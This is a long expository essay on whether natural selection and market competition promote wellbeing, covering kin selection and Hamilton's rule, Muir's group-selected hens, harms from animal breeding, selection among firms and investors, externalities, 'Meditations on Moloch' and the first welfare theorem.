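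The argument from numbers depends mostly on young animals, but data on them are the scarcest. Wild Animal Initiative's *Age-specific survivorship frames the expected value of wild animal welfare* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that an animal's average daily welfare at a given age is proportional to its chance of surviving that age, because the disease, hunger and predators that kill some animals also cause chronic stress in others. If this is right, young animals in species with many offspring have the worst daily welfare as well as the shortest lives. But the hypothesis only compares ages, and it does not establish how low the chance of survival must be for an animal's days to be bad on balance.

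*The expected value of wild animal welfare is framed by age* adds that a life is enjoyable on the whole only if its pleasures make up for the pain of its death. The cause of death may change with age. If the young of a species mostly starve while the adults are mostly killed by predators, even a good estimate of how adults die would not show how bad the typical death is.

### Why larger broods win

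Selection can favor larger broods even when they lower total wellbeing, and showing this doesn't require these measurements. Ng imagines an asexual animal that has ten offspring, of which three survive. If each survivor's life is worth +2 and each early death −1, the brood's total is 6 − 7 = −1. With only five offspring and two survivors, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. Selection still favors the larger brood because more of its offspring survive.

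Now suppose the short lives were pleasant and worth +1 each. The larger brood would total 13 and the smaller one 7. Selection would favor the larger brood as before, because brood size evolves according to the number of survivors, whatever life is like for the rest.

Ng adds that the extra deaths may not lead to more adults. In a standard model of competing species, the sizes at which populations settle don't depend on their birth rates. If all the animals in such a model had fewer young, fewer would die early and just as many adults would live. Selection prevents this because it favors animals that leave more surviving offspring than their competitors.

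Natural selection therefore doesn't ensure that animals have good lives. This is a weaker claim than Horta's claim that most wild animals have bad lives, and it would still be true if most of their lives turned out to be good.

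## When selection produces cooperation and health

The human body contains about thirty trillion cells, and in most people they work together for decades before any of them forms a dangerous tumor. Natural selection produced this cooperation, which is the best biological evidence for expecting competition to turn out well. Even the helpers who disappeared in the earlier example could have prospered if the population had been divided into groups.

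### Help among relatives

In that example, a helper had a fitness of 1 + 3*p* and a non-helper 2 + 3*p*, where *p* was the share of helpers in the whole population. Suppose instead that the animals live in separate groups, *p* is the share of helpers in an animal's own group, and helpers are rare. If four unrelated mothers start a group and one of them is a helper, a quarter of the group will help, because offspring are copies of their mothers. Each helper then has a fitness of 1.75. Most non-helpers live in groups without helpers and have a fitness of 2, so helping dies out. But a helper's fitness is 2.5 if two mothers start the group and 4 if only one does, so in both cases helping spreads.

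In 1964 Hamilton gave the general condition, now called Hamilton's rule. Help spreads when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipients gain, and *r* is their relatedness to the helper. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipients are than random members of the population to share the helper's genes. In the example, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so *r* must be above one-third. It is one-quarter with four founders and one-half with two. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote Hamilton's own values for sexual species, which include one-half for full siblings and one-eighth for cousins.

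*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) estimated all three quantities for a small British bird. Predators destroy most long-tailed tit nests, and some of the parents who lose their young then help to feed another pair's chicks. The average helper's relatedness to these chicks is only 0.16. One helper adds about 0.292 to the number of young males that survive to breed, or 0.0467 after weighting by relatedness. Helpers also make the chicks' father slightly more likely to survive, which raises the total to 0.0479. But helping seems to cut the helper's own chance of surviving the year from 0.79 to 0.56, a loss worth 0.0287 in future offspring, so the benefit exceeds the loss by two-thirds.

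The margin is uncertain. At the bottom of the researchers' range for the effect on chicks, the benefit would be about 0.019 and the rule would fail. They also had to infer the loss, because helpers survive better than birds that pass up the chance to help, apparently because helpers are in better condition to begin with. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* argues more generally that such field studies don't strictly test the rule, since they start with a behavior that selection has presumably already favored. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* avoided this problem with an experiment in which simulated robots evolved, and the rule correctly predicted when they became altruistic.

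Biologists still argue about how general Hamilton's rule is. According to van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, they agree that it works when the effects of helping simply add up. They don't add up when, for example, two animals can bring down prey only together, and van Veelen derives more complicated rules for such cases. Wild and West defend Hamilton's approach against the separate criticism that it ignores the help an individual receives. They reply that crediting an animal with both the help it gives and the help it gets would count some offspring twice.

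Selection can favor helping even when it harms the helper. If the estimate for long-tailed tits is right, helping makes a bird considerably more likely to die.

### Help between unrelated animals

Unrelated animals can also gain by helping each other if they meet repeatedly, as the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971. Suppose that each time two animals meet, each can give up 1 unit of food to bring the other 3. After every meeting, there is a chance *w* that they meet again. Two animals that always help gain 2 units each per meeting, or 2/(1 − *w*) on average over the relationship. An animal that never helps gains 3 units from a helpful partner once, and then nothing if the partner stops helping. Helping is therefore better when 2/(1 − *w*) is more than 3, which requires *w* to be above one-third. In general the condition is *wb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with *w* in place of relatedness.

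Vampire bats seem to reciprocate help. A bat can starve after about three nights without blood, and bats that have fed often regurgitate some for a hungry companion. In a captive colony, Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson found that the food a bat had previously received from a companion predicted its donations to that companion better than relatedness did. But reciprocity has trouble getting started, because the first animal to help where no others do loses food and gets none back.

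Some animals can leave a bad partner. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, though they prefer to bite off the fish's nutritious mucus. Redouan Bshary observed that fish which roam widely switch to another cleaner after poor service, and that cleaners attend to these fish first. Fish with small territories, which can reach only one cleaner, have to wait. Partner choice therefore protects mainly those who have an alternative. Cooperation between partners also need not benefit anyone else, as when male dolphins form alliances to herd a female.

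### How rivals became parts of one body

Relatives and regular partners still have separate offspring. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes the major evolutionary transitions as events in which things that once reproduced independently became parts of a new individual. For example, single cells became animals, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. The partners in both cases were relatives, but the ancestors of the complex cell were unrelated microbes, so their union also required some way of making them reproduce together.

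Animals avoid much of the conflict between their cells by starting life as a single cell. All of an animal's cells descend from one fertilized egg, so their relatedness is 1 apart from new mutations. If the egg carries a mutation that makes cells selfish, every cell inherits it. The selfish cells then have no cooperative neighbors to exploit, and the body probably fails.

Fair inheritance removes another source of conflict. Meiosis normally gives each copy of a gene an equal chance of being passed on, so a gene can usually gain only if the body does. Suppressor genes block many of the genes that bias those odds in their own favor. Mitochondria, the descendants of one of those ancient microbes, have their own DNA, and most animals inherit them only from the mother. This prevents the two parents' mitochondria from competing inside the same cell, but it also lets mutations that harm only males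 persist, since males don't pass them on.

Policing can work even when relatedness is low. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, her brothers, is 0.25. If the queen has mated with *n* males, the worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

A honeybee worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. If the queen mated with one male, the worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.375, so her genes do better if her sisters breed. If the queen mated with ten males, that average falls to 0.15, and the worker's genes do better if she destroys her sisters' eggs and leaves the queen's. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, and workers eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay, a behavior called policing. Only about one male in a thousand is a worker's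 son. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps and found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs where policing was more effective.

All these arrangements leave a part with little to gain except through the success of the whole. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, uses the Price equation to separate selection between groups from selection within them. He shows that groups will look designed for their own success only if something almost eliminates selection within them. Otherwise selection may favor traits that make the group less successful, as it did among the helpers.

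### Muir's hens

Poultry breeders can impose this condition themselves. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers commonly cut off the tips of their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began breeding White Leghorns with their beaks left whole. He housed the daughters of each rooster together, then kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group had done (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*).

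| Annual results in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the hens' death rate was no higher than that of unselected hens living alone, which was 9.1 percent a year.

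These generations lived in different years, so better conditions could explain part of the change. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison of three lines of hens kept in the same kind of cage, twelve to a cage. By 58 weeks of age, 20 percent of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54 percent of the unselected line and 89 percent of a modern commercial line. The lights were bright and the hens' beaks were untrimmed, so all three figures are probably higher than they would be on a farm.

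Breeders had chosen the commercial hens' ancestors mainly for output in cages that held one bird each, though people often retell this experiment as if the hens descended from the best layer in each shared cage. The commercial hens still laid the most eggs when they lived alone. But a hen that lives alone has no cage mates to injure, so breeders can't tell from her record whether she is a bully.

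Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the arithmetic. A hen's genes affect her own output and that of each of her *n* − 1 cage mates, so her total genetic value is

*A*_D + (*n* − 1)*A*_S,

where *A*_D is the effect on herself and *A*_S the effect on each companion. Suppose that in a cage of nine, a hen's genes add 10 eggs to her own output and take 2 from each of the others. She looks like the best layer, but her genes reduce the cage's output by 6 eggs.

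Ellen and colleagues used measurements from crossbred hens to calculate how one generation of selection would change survival. Choosing the longest-lived individuals from cages of unrelated hens would shorten average survival by 8 days. Equally strong selection of whole groups would lengthen it by 10 days if the hens in each group were unrelated and by 24 days if they were full sisters. In purebred hens, choosing individuals would also lengthen survival, because genes that helped a hen survive did not generally harm her companions.

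In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) bred two lines of quail for weight at 43 days, with the same strength of selection, crowding, feed and statistical method. One line lived in family groups and the other in groups of unrelated birds. A bird's weight depends partly on how its companions treat it. In a family group, those companions share many of its genes, so its weight also reflects how those genes affect other birds. The family line gained 1.30 grams per round of selection, compared with 0.13 grams for the other line. It also had a lower death rate, 6.6 percent compared with 8.5 percent.

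Results under commercial conditions were less dramatic. Ellen and colleagues describe a program that chose hens by how long their caged relatives survived. The selected hens lived 13 days longer than controls in one generation, 12 days less in another and 19 days longer in a third. Selection was weak because the breeders had to mate the birds before most of the survival data were in.

Egg output was a good criterion because sick hens lay fewer eggs and dead hens lay none. *Changes in Blood Metabolites, Intestinal Microbiota Composition and Gene Expression* compared four sets of cages, chosen from a larger study for high or low egg output and shell strength. It found that the share of hens with severe organ disease largely explained the differences in output. But a hen can lay well in a cage with no nest and no room to dust-bathe. Muir and colleagues acknowledge that barren cages reduce hens'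 quality of life. They also suggest that gentler hens might allow farmers to put more birds in the same space, which would offset some of the hens' gains.

### Flat-faced dogs and fast-growing chickens

Muir's method is an example of breeder selection, in which people set the criteria and decide which variants to copy. Breeders have used the same power to make other animals less healthy.

Buyers like the flat faces of pugs and French bulldogs, but the soft tissue inside these dogs' heads has not shrunk as much as the skull, and it can block the airway. In 2015 Rowena Packer and her colleagues reported that the risk of obstructed breathing rises steeply as the muzzle gets shorter. A 2024 study of more than half a million British dogs found that flat-faced breeds typically live about 11 years, over a year less than dogs with medium-length muzzles. Many of these dogs also need help to reproduce.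 In a British survey published in 2010, more than 80 percent of bulldog and French bulldog litters were born by cesarean section. The French bulldog's genes still spread because people want the puppies and surgeons deliver them, and in 2022 the breed became the most commonly registered in the United States.

Breeders have selected broilers, the chickens raised for meat, for fast growth. Martin Zuidhof and his colleagues gave the same feed to a 2005 commercial strain and a strain left unselected since 1957. At eight weeks, the 2005 birds weighed 4.2 kilograms and the 1957 birds 0.9. Fast growth puts a heavy load on young legs. Toby Knowles and his colleagues examined 51,000 British broilers at about 40 days old and found that 27.6 percent walked poorly and 3.3 percent could hardly walk. Lameness probably hurts, since in another experiment lame broilers ate more of a feed containing a painkiller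 than birds that walked normally did.

Weight may also be a problem for these birds' parents, which live much longer. *High levels of contact dermatitis and decreased mobility in broiler breeders* compared five genetic lines and found that 4.3 to 10.3 percent of the birds died. Pens with heavier birds laid fewer eggs and tended to have more deaths, though the link with deaths fell just short of statistical significance. These parent birds would become too heavy to breed well if they ate freely, so farmers normally restrict their feed, and many of the birds are hungry for much of their lives.

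Muir selected hens by the egg production of their whole cage, so a hen that harmed her cage mates lowered the total he was selecting for. But a broiler with painful legs can still reach its selling weight in six weeks, and a pug's labored breathing doesn't make its face less appealing. Stronger selection on the same criteria would have produced calmer hens sooner, but it would also have given pugs flatter faces. Breeders can improve animals' health by changing the criteria. One broiler company began to select against leg defects as well, and researchers reported that the defects became less common over 25 years.

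### When a group grows and its members do worse

In nature, nobody sets the criteria for selection, and a group succeeds by growing or by founding more groups. Its members' health matters only as far as it contributes to this. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies because her barbed sting stays in the skin, but stinging helps protect the colony's honey.

Farming may have had a similar effect on people. Between the start of agriculture and the time of Christ, the world's population grew from a few million to perhaps 200 million. Ancient DNA shows that the descendants of farmers from Anatolia replaced much of Europe's forager population. In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published a collection of studies of skeletons from around the world. Most of the studies suggested that health had declined when people took up farming. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, tooth defects from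 childhood illness or hunger and signs of infection in bones both became more common after people began to rely on maize. Estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

James Wood and his colleagues challenged this reading in 1992. Most diseases take time to mark a bone, so someone who dies quickly leaves a healthy-looking skeleton, and more damaged bones could mean that more people survived their illnesses. Average age at death is also misleading in a growing population. If half of all people die at 5 and half at 50, the average age in the cemetery is 27.5 when the population is constant. If births grow by 1 percent a year, those who die at 50 come from a much smaller generation than the children who die at 5, and the average falls to 22.5 even though nobody's chances of dying at either age have changed. At 0.1 percent a year, it falls only to 27, so growth could explain most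 of the decline at Dickson Mounds only if it was very fast.

Height is another indication of health, because hungry or sick children grow less. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and her colleagues published a study of 167 ancient Europeans that used DNA to adjust for inherited differences in height. After this adjustment, early farmers were about 4 centimeters shorter than earlier people. But a larger study of skeletons, published the next year by Jay Stock and his colleagues, found that people in some regions had become shorter before farming began, while height stayed stable in the Levant and China, where farming developed gradually. Health therefore seems to have declined in some places, but not everywhere.

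Researchers can observe part of the process among the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom still move from camp to camp while others have settled and begun to farm. Abigail Page and her colleagues reported in 2016 that the settled Agta had more infections and lost more of their children, but settled mothers still ended up with more living children because they had so many more births.

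## What competition among firms selects for

The settled Agta became more numerous even though more of them were sick. A firm can also grow while its workers or neighbors do worse, but the economists who first applied natural selection to firms asked instead whether competition makes firms efficient even if the people running them don't know what they are doing.

### Alchian, Friedman and their critics

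*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that an economist can predict which kinds of firms will last without assuming that their managers understand why. Firms that make profits survive, and firms that make losses disappear. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving the next day, although none of them planned it. Among firms, imitation takes the place of heredity, and innovation, including botched attempts at imitation, takes the place of mutation.

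Alchian argued that firms survive by doing better than their actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf," so survivors need not be making as much profit as possible. Long survival is not good evidence of skill either. Alchian borrows an example in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company that has lasted a century may also have been lucky, and nobody can tell without knowing how many companies started.

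Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms that happen to behave as if they were maximizing their returns will prosper and expand, while others will lose resources. He concluded that economists can assume firms maximize profit, whatever managers say about how they set prices.

Sidney Winter examined this claim in his doctoral dissertation. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls that the conclusion in his models depended on several assumptions that Friedman had never mentioned. One requirement is some form of inheritance. If a firm earns a large profit by charging the right price this year, its growth won't make good pricing more common unless the firm keeps pricing well. In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter and Richard Nelson proposed that firms carry forward their routines, such as the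 way a store reorders stock. In *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (2002), Nelson and Winter say that both learning and selection shape these routines.

Selection through reinvested profits can be very slow. Suppose one way of running a factory returns 10 percent a year, another returns 8 percent, and all firms reinvest everything. If the better method starts with a tenth of the industry's capital, it will take about 240 years to reach nine-tenths, which is longer than most technologies last.

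The firms that last are also not always the ones that earn the most for their owners. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. If a firm's profits vary by chance and it maximizes the expected value of its dividends, it will pay out everything beyond a limited reserve, and a long enough run of losses will eventually use that reserve up. A firm that keeps more money than its owners would like has a better chance of surviving.

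Even without bad luck, Friedman's conclusion holds only in part. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modeled firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, and found that under reasonable conditions those that maximize profit drive out the rest. But the economy may never become efficient. As a firm expands, the price of its product falls, and other firms become more profitable and expand. If prices respond strongly enough, this cycle never ends, and firms keep making too much of some goods and too little of others.

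### Selection among firms and change within them

A firm can copy a rival's advantages, as when a bakery buys the same oven as its competitor, but a gazelle can't copy the legs of a faster gazelle. Managers also plan, so the changes they try are not random in the way mutations are, though many still fail. Firms merge and sell off divisions, which can make it hard to say which firm descends from which. And unlike trees, which can't agree to stay short, firms compete under laws that people can change, such as a city's limit on the height of its buildings.

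Copying and planning change firms without any selection among them, and economists have tried to measure these changes separately from selection. Suppose two bakeries each use half of a town's baking hours. One makes 12 loaves an hour and the other 8, so the average is 10. If the better bakery grows to 60 percent of the hours, the average rises to 10.4. If each bakery also learns to make one more loaf an hour, the average rises to 11.4. The two terms of the Price equation divide the total gain of 1.4 loaves into 0.4 from selection and 1 from improvement within the bakeries.

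Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all the growth in output per worker in American retail trade in the 1990s came from productive new stores replacing unproductive old ones. Selection seems to explain nearly all of this growth, though many of the new stores belonged to national chains, so much of it was successful firms copying themselves. Across the whole economy, existing firms appear to matter more. Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2019) studied American businesses from 1983 to 2013 and concluded that most growth came from existing firms, and that firms contributed more by improving their own products than by taking over the products of others. They inferred this indirectly, from patterns of job creation and loss. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2020) give more weight to shifts between firms, attributing about half of American productivity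 growth between 1997 and 2015 to the expansion of firms that charge well above their costs. Such firms tend to produce too little, so the economy gains when they grow.

Many inefficient firms stay in business. Chad Syverson found that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the range produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom.

A firm survives by being profitable, which it can be without being efficient. Most older studies measured a plant's productivity by its sales because they lacked data on prices. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries such as bread and concrete, where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Suppose one plant makes 100 loads of concrete and sells them at $100 each, while another uses the same labor and materials to make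 only 90 but sells them at $120 each. The first plant is more efficient, but the second takes in $10,800 against the first's $10,000. The study found that efficiency and strong demand each help a plant survive, and that demand matters more.

Efficient plants tend to charge less, so studies based on sales had understated how much efficiency helps. Those studies had also made new plants look less productive than they were, because Foster and colleagues found that young producers charge lower prices than established ones. Competition therefore rewards efficiency, perhaps more than economists had thought, but it also rewards the ability to charge a high price. A plant may be able to charge more because its customers like its service or because they have no other supplier, and we can't tell which from its profits.

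### Who ends up with the wealth

Firms also need money from investors. If investors who judge firms well grow richer than those who judge badly, more and more capital should go to good firms. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a simple model of how this could work.

Suppose that 60 percent of seasons are wet. Ann knows this, but Bob thinks wet and dry seasons are equally likely. Each season both of them spend 5 percent of their wealth and bet the rest, Ann putting 60 percent of her bets on wet weather and Bob 50 percent. The total amounts bet determine the odds. After a wet season, Ann's wealth relative to Bob's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and after a dry one by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If they start out equally rich and 60 of the next 100 seasons are wet, Ann ends up with

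1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5 times

as much as Bob. Her share of the wealth follows the same rule as the share of a variant in an asexual population, with the probability she gave to the actual weather in place of fitness.

Now suppose that Bob spends only 2 percent of his wealth each season. After the same 100 seasons, he is about three times as rich as Ann despite his mistake. In general, a trader's long-run success depends on the index

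*s* = log *β* − *I*,

where *β* measures patience (here, the share of wealth saved) and *I* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Ann's index is −0.051 and Bob's is −0.040. Anyone whose index is below the highest eventually loses nearly everything, so Bob ends up with almost all the wealth, and the market's odds come to reflect his mistaken belief.

This result extends well beyond weather bets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives if markets are complete (people can trade claims on every possible event) and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. If everyone is equally patient, the accurate traders win. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) had already shown this under somewhat narrower assumptions. It also describes a 1992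 result by Blume and Easley that, among traders who save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. If nobody follows that rule, the most accurate traders need not become the richest.

These theorems predict who will own the most, much as fitness predicts who will have the most descendants, but they don't measure how well anyone lives. When Ann and Bob each have $1,000, Ann spends $50 a season and Bob spends $20. Ann becomes poor because she prefers to enjoy more of her money early, which may be a good choice by her own standards. A sensible but cautious investor can also lose out to one who takes the risks that make wealth grow fastest.

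The theorems also have limits as predictions. Real markets are incomplete, so if overconfident traders bid up the price of an asset, sensible ones may decide it is a bad time to save, spend more, and gradually disappear from the market. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that even when investors differ only in their beliefs, the mistaken ones take an extremely long time to disappear. If their preferences also differ even slightly, a badly mistaken investor can come to dominate the market.

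Even where selection works as the theory predicts, it can leave people worse off. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes two equally patient traders who each think a different one of two possible events has a 60 percent chance of happening. They bet until each will have 0.6 units to consume if her event happens and 0.4 if it doesn't. If the events are about equally likely, both would do better on average with a steady 0.5, because losing 0.1 hurts more than gaining 0.1 helps. Over many rounds, the less accurate trader heads toward ruin. Limits on trading could prevent this, but the regulators who set them don't know the true odds either.

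### When the dirtier firm wins

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose two paper mills on the same river differ only in whether they treat their waste.

| Dollars per ton of paper | Clean mill | Dirty mill |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary costs | 80 | 80 |
| Waste treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Profit | 10 | 20 |
| Harm to people downstream | 0 | 30 |
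| Profit minus harm | 10 | −10 |

If both mills reinvest their profits, and the equipment to make another ton a year costs $100, the clean mill grows by 10 percent a year and the dirty one by 20 percent. The covariance between a mill's growth and the good it does is therefore negative. After ten years the dirty mill is 2.4 times as large as the clean one. Once the extra paper pushes the price below $90, the clean mill loses money on every ton and has to stop treating its waste or close, however much its owner cares about the river.

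Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus (2011) estimated that in several American industries, including coal-fired power, air pollution did more damage than the industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. People would not necessarily have been better off without the electricity, since it is often worth more to them than they pay for it. But making the power plants pay for the damage would have reduced their pollution.

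Firms can also waste money on contests with each other. Suppose two soft-drink companies each make $50 million a year, and a $10 million advertising campaign takes $15 million in profit from the rival. A company that advertises alone makes $55 million and leaves its rival with $35 million. When both advertise, each makes $40 million, but a company that stopped alone would make only $35 million. Trees that compete for light by growing taller are in a similar position. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies at first spent less on advertising and earned more. Advertising isn't always wasteful, though. Lee Benham found in 1972 that eyeglasses were more expensive in states that banned advertisements for them, presumably because customers had trouble comparing prices.

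### "Meditations on Moloch"

Scott Alexander's 2014 blog essay "Meditations on Moloch" gives the best-known general version of this argument. One of its examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if all the farms use one, each earns $700. But a farm that switches its filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others therefore have reason to switch theirs off too, until all the farms earn nothing again.

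Alexander claims that, in general, when people compete for one thing and can get ahead by giving up something else they value, those who give it up win. The rest copy them or disappear, until nobody is ahead and the thing they valued is gone.

He also describes four things that can prevent this: spare resources, physical limits on what competitors can sacrifice, governments or agreements that stop the contest, and firms' need for customers and workers. A coffee plantation fighting for survival can't let its coffee become too bad or its wages too low, because people would buy or work elsewhere. This protects workers only if they can find other jobs, as wide-ranging fish can find other cleaner wrasse.

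The argument is sound where competition is intense, but competition often isn't intense. If a factory can survive while making half as much as its best rival from the same inputs, another can probably survive while spending a tenth of its revenue on clean water. Weak selection among firms therefore counts against Friedman's argument, and it should somewhat reassure anyone worried about Alexander's.

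### When profit tracks benefit

The case for markets is strongest when everyone affected takes part in the trade. A customer pays $5 for a loaf only if she would rather have the loaf than the money, and the baker gets flour and labor only by paying what their suppliers will accept. If the baker still makes a profit, the loaf was worth more to the customer than the flour and labor were to the people who supplied them. A bakery that grows by selling more loaves at a profit therefore does more good, at least if customers are good judges of what benefits them.

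A theorem in economics makes this more precise. Under perfect competition with complete markets and no externalities, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem is about prices rather than selection. It assumes firms already maximize profit, and it would hold even if no firm ever failed. A Pareto-optimal outcome can also leave some people destitute.

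The same reasoning applies to harms to outsiders when property rights or liability make the owner bear them. A herder who owns the whole pasture loses by overgrazing it. If people downstream can sue the dirty mill for the $30 of harm it does per ton, its profit of $20 a ton becomes a loss of $10, and its owner will spend $10 a ton on treatment instead. A pollution tax of anything over $10 a ton would have the same effect. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle such matters without a tax, by bargaining, if bargaining were easy, but it rarely is when thousands of households are involved.

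Rules like these have worked on a large scale. In 1990 the United States capped sulfur dioxide from power plants and let their owners trade permits to emit it. By 2021 these emissions had fallen by more than 90 percent, though later regulations and cheap natural gas caused part of the drop.

Externalities can also be benefits. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. By this measure, selection by profit rewards inventors far too little, and a successful company may do much more good than its profits indicate.

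### How much to credit to selection

Average income worldwide has risen about fourteenfold since 1820, and the rise began in market economies. South Koreans are well over ten times as rich as North Koreans and live about ten years longer, although the two countries shared a culture and history until 1945. This comparison is powerful evidence against central planning but not evidence for competition without rules, because South Korea has had courts, property rights, public schools and an active industrial policy as well as competing firms.

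Russia in the 1990s is closer to a test of competition with weak rules. The government freed prices and sold off state firms before it had reliable courts or enforceable contracts. Output fell sharply, and men's life expectancy dropped by about six years between 1990 and 1994. The collapse of Soviet trade and a surge in drinking also contributed to these declines.

In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston compared countries and estimated that income growth explained only 10 to 25 percent of the increase in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from advances such as vaccines, antibiotics and insect control, which even poor countries could adopt. Companies made many of these products, but governments often paid for and delivered them.

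Nobody has calculated what share of these gains came from selection among firms. The productivity studies suggest the share is substantial, but in most industries firms also improve a great deal by inventing and copying. Competition encourages inventing and copying too, since a manager who fears bankruptcy has a reason to learn from a rival before the firm fails. But the same fear would lead the owner of the clean mill to stop treating its waste, unless the law made the dirty mill pay for its pollution.

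## Whether consumer choice makes markets serve human welfare

The dirty paper mill could outgrow the clean one because the people it harmed were not its customers. Defenders of markets point out that most firms depend on people who can refuse to pay. A bakery has to make bread that somebody wants, while a hawk can take its prey by force. If customers select which firms grow, the practices that spread should be the ones that please customers.

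### The consumer as captain

The economist Ludwig von Mises gave this argument its classic form in *Human Action* (1949). He wrote that business owners steer the ship but the consumer is the captain. An owner who ignores what consumers want loses money and eventually the business, and someone who serves them better takes over. Mises compared each penny spent to a vote. He thought the market was better than an election in one respect, which is that minorities also get what they vote for. Publishers print poetry as well as detective stories, and bakeries make bread for people on special diets.

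The investor Marc Andreessen writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that markets and technology together make "natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas." On this view, customers are something like breeders, since they decide which products firms keep making and copying. But a customer usually judges a product by what it does for her. Nobody judges the combined effect of everyone's purchases the way Muir judged his hens by the output of the whole cage.

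Andreessen's main evidence is Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create. Nordhaus based the estimate on data on productivity and profits in American business from 1948 to 2001. If an innovation cuts the cost of making a lamp from $10 to $6, the innovator could still charge $10 and keep the extra $4. Nordhaus concluded that innovators can seldom do this for long, and that most of the gain goes to consumers through lower prices. Andreessen infers that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio."

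But the estimate measures those gains in money, so it assumes that people benefit from what they buy. In the 1880s, James Bonsack's rolling machine made cigarettes much cheaper to produce, and prices fell. Nordhaus's method counts a saving like this as a benefit to smokers, without subtracting the harm from lung cancer.

Money votes are also unequal. Mises accepted this but argued that the rich got their extra votes by serving consumers well and can keep them only by continuing to do so. Even if that justifies their wealth, unequal votes can still direct production away from what poor people need. The drug eflornithine cures sleeping sickness, which is usually fatal without treatment, but its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because the patients, mostly poor Africans, could not pay enough. In 2000 the same compound went on sale in the United States as a cream that reduces women's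 facial hair. Production for sleeping sickness resumed in 2001, after a public campaign.

### The first welfare theorem

The strongest theoretical support for consumer choice is the theorem that perfect competition leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved the modern version of this result, the first welfare theorem, in the 1950s.

Suppose a market has settled, and someone proposes a different distribution of goods that would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, Ann's new basket must cost more than she can afford, or she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought it and spent the difference on something more. Together, the new baskets therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. But incomes, including profits, add up to the value of everything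 the economy supplies, and firms that maximize profit already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices. The economy therefore cannot supply the new baskets.

The proof fails if Ann doesn't know what she is buying, because she may then pass up a better basket she could afford. It also fails if other people's purchases affect her, or if a firm has enough market power to raise its price by producing less. Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, add that people must be able to coordinate. Otherwise they may ruin a shared resource, as Hardin's herders did.

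Even if all these conditions hold, "better off" in the theorem means only that Ann gets something she prefers. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a craving for more. If a company sold it, customers would keep buying it, and by the theorem's standard there would be nothing to improve.

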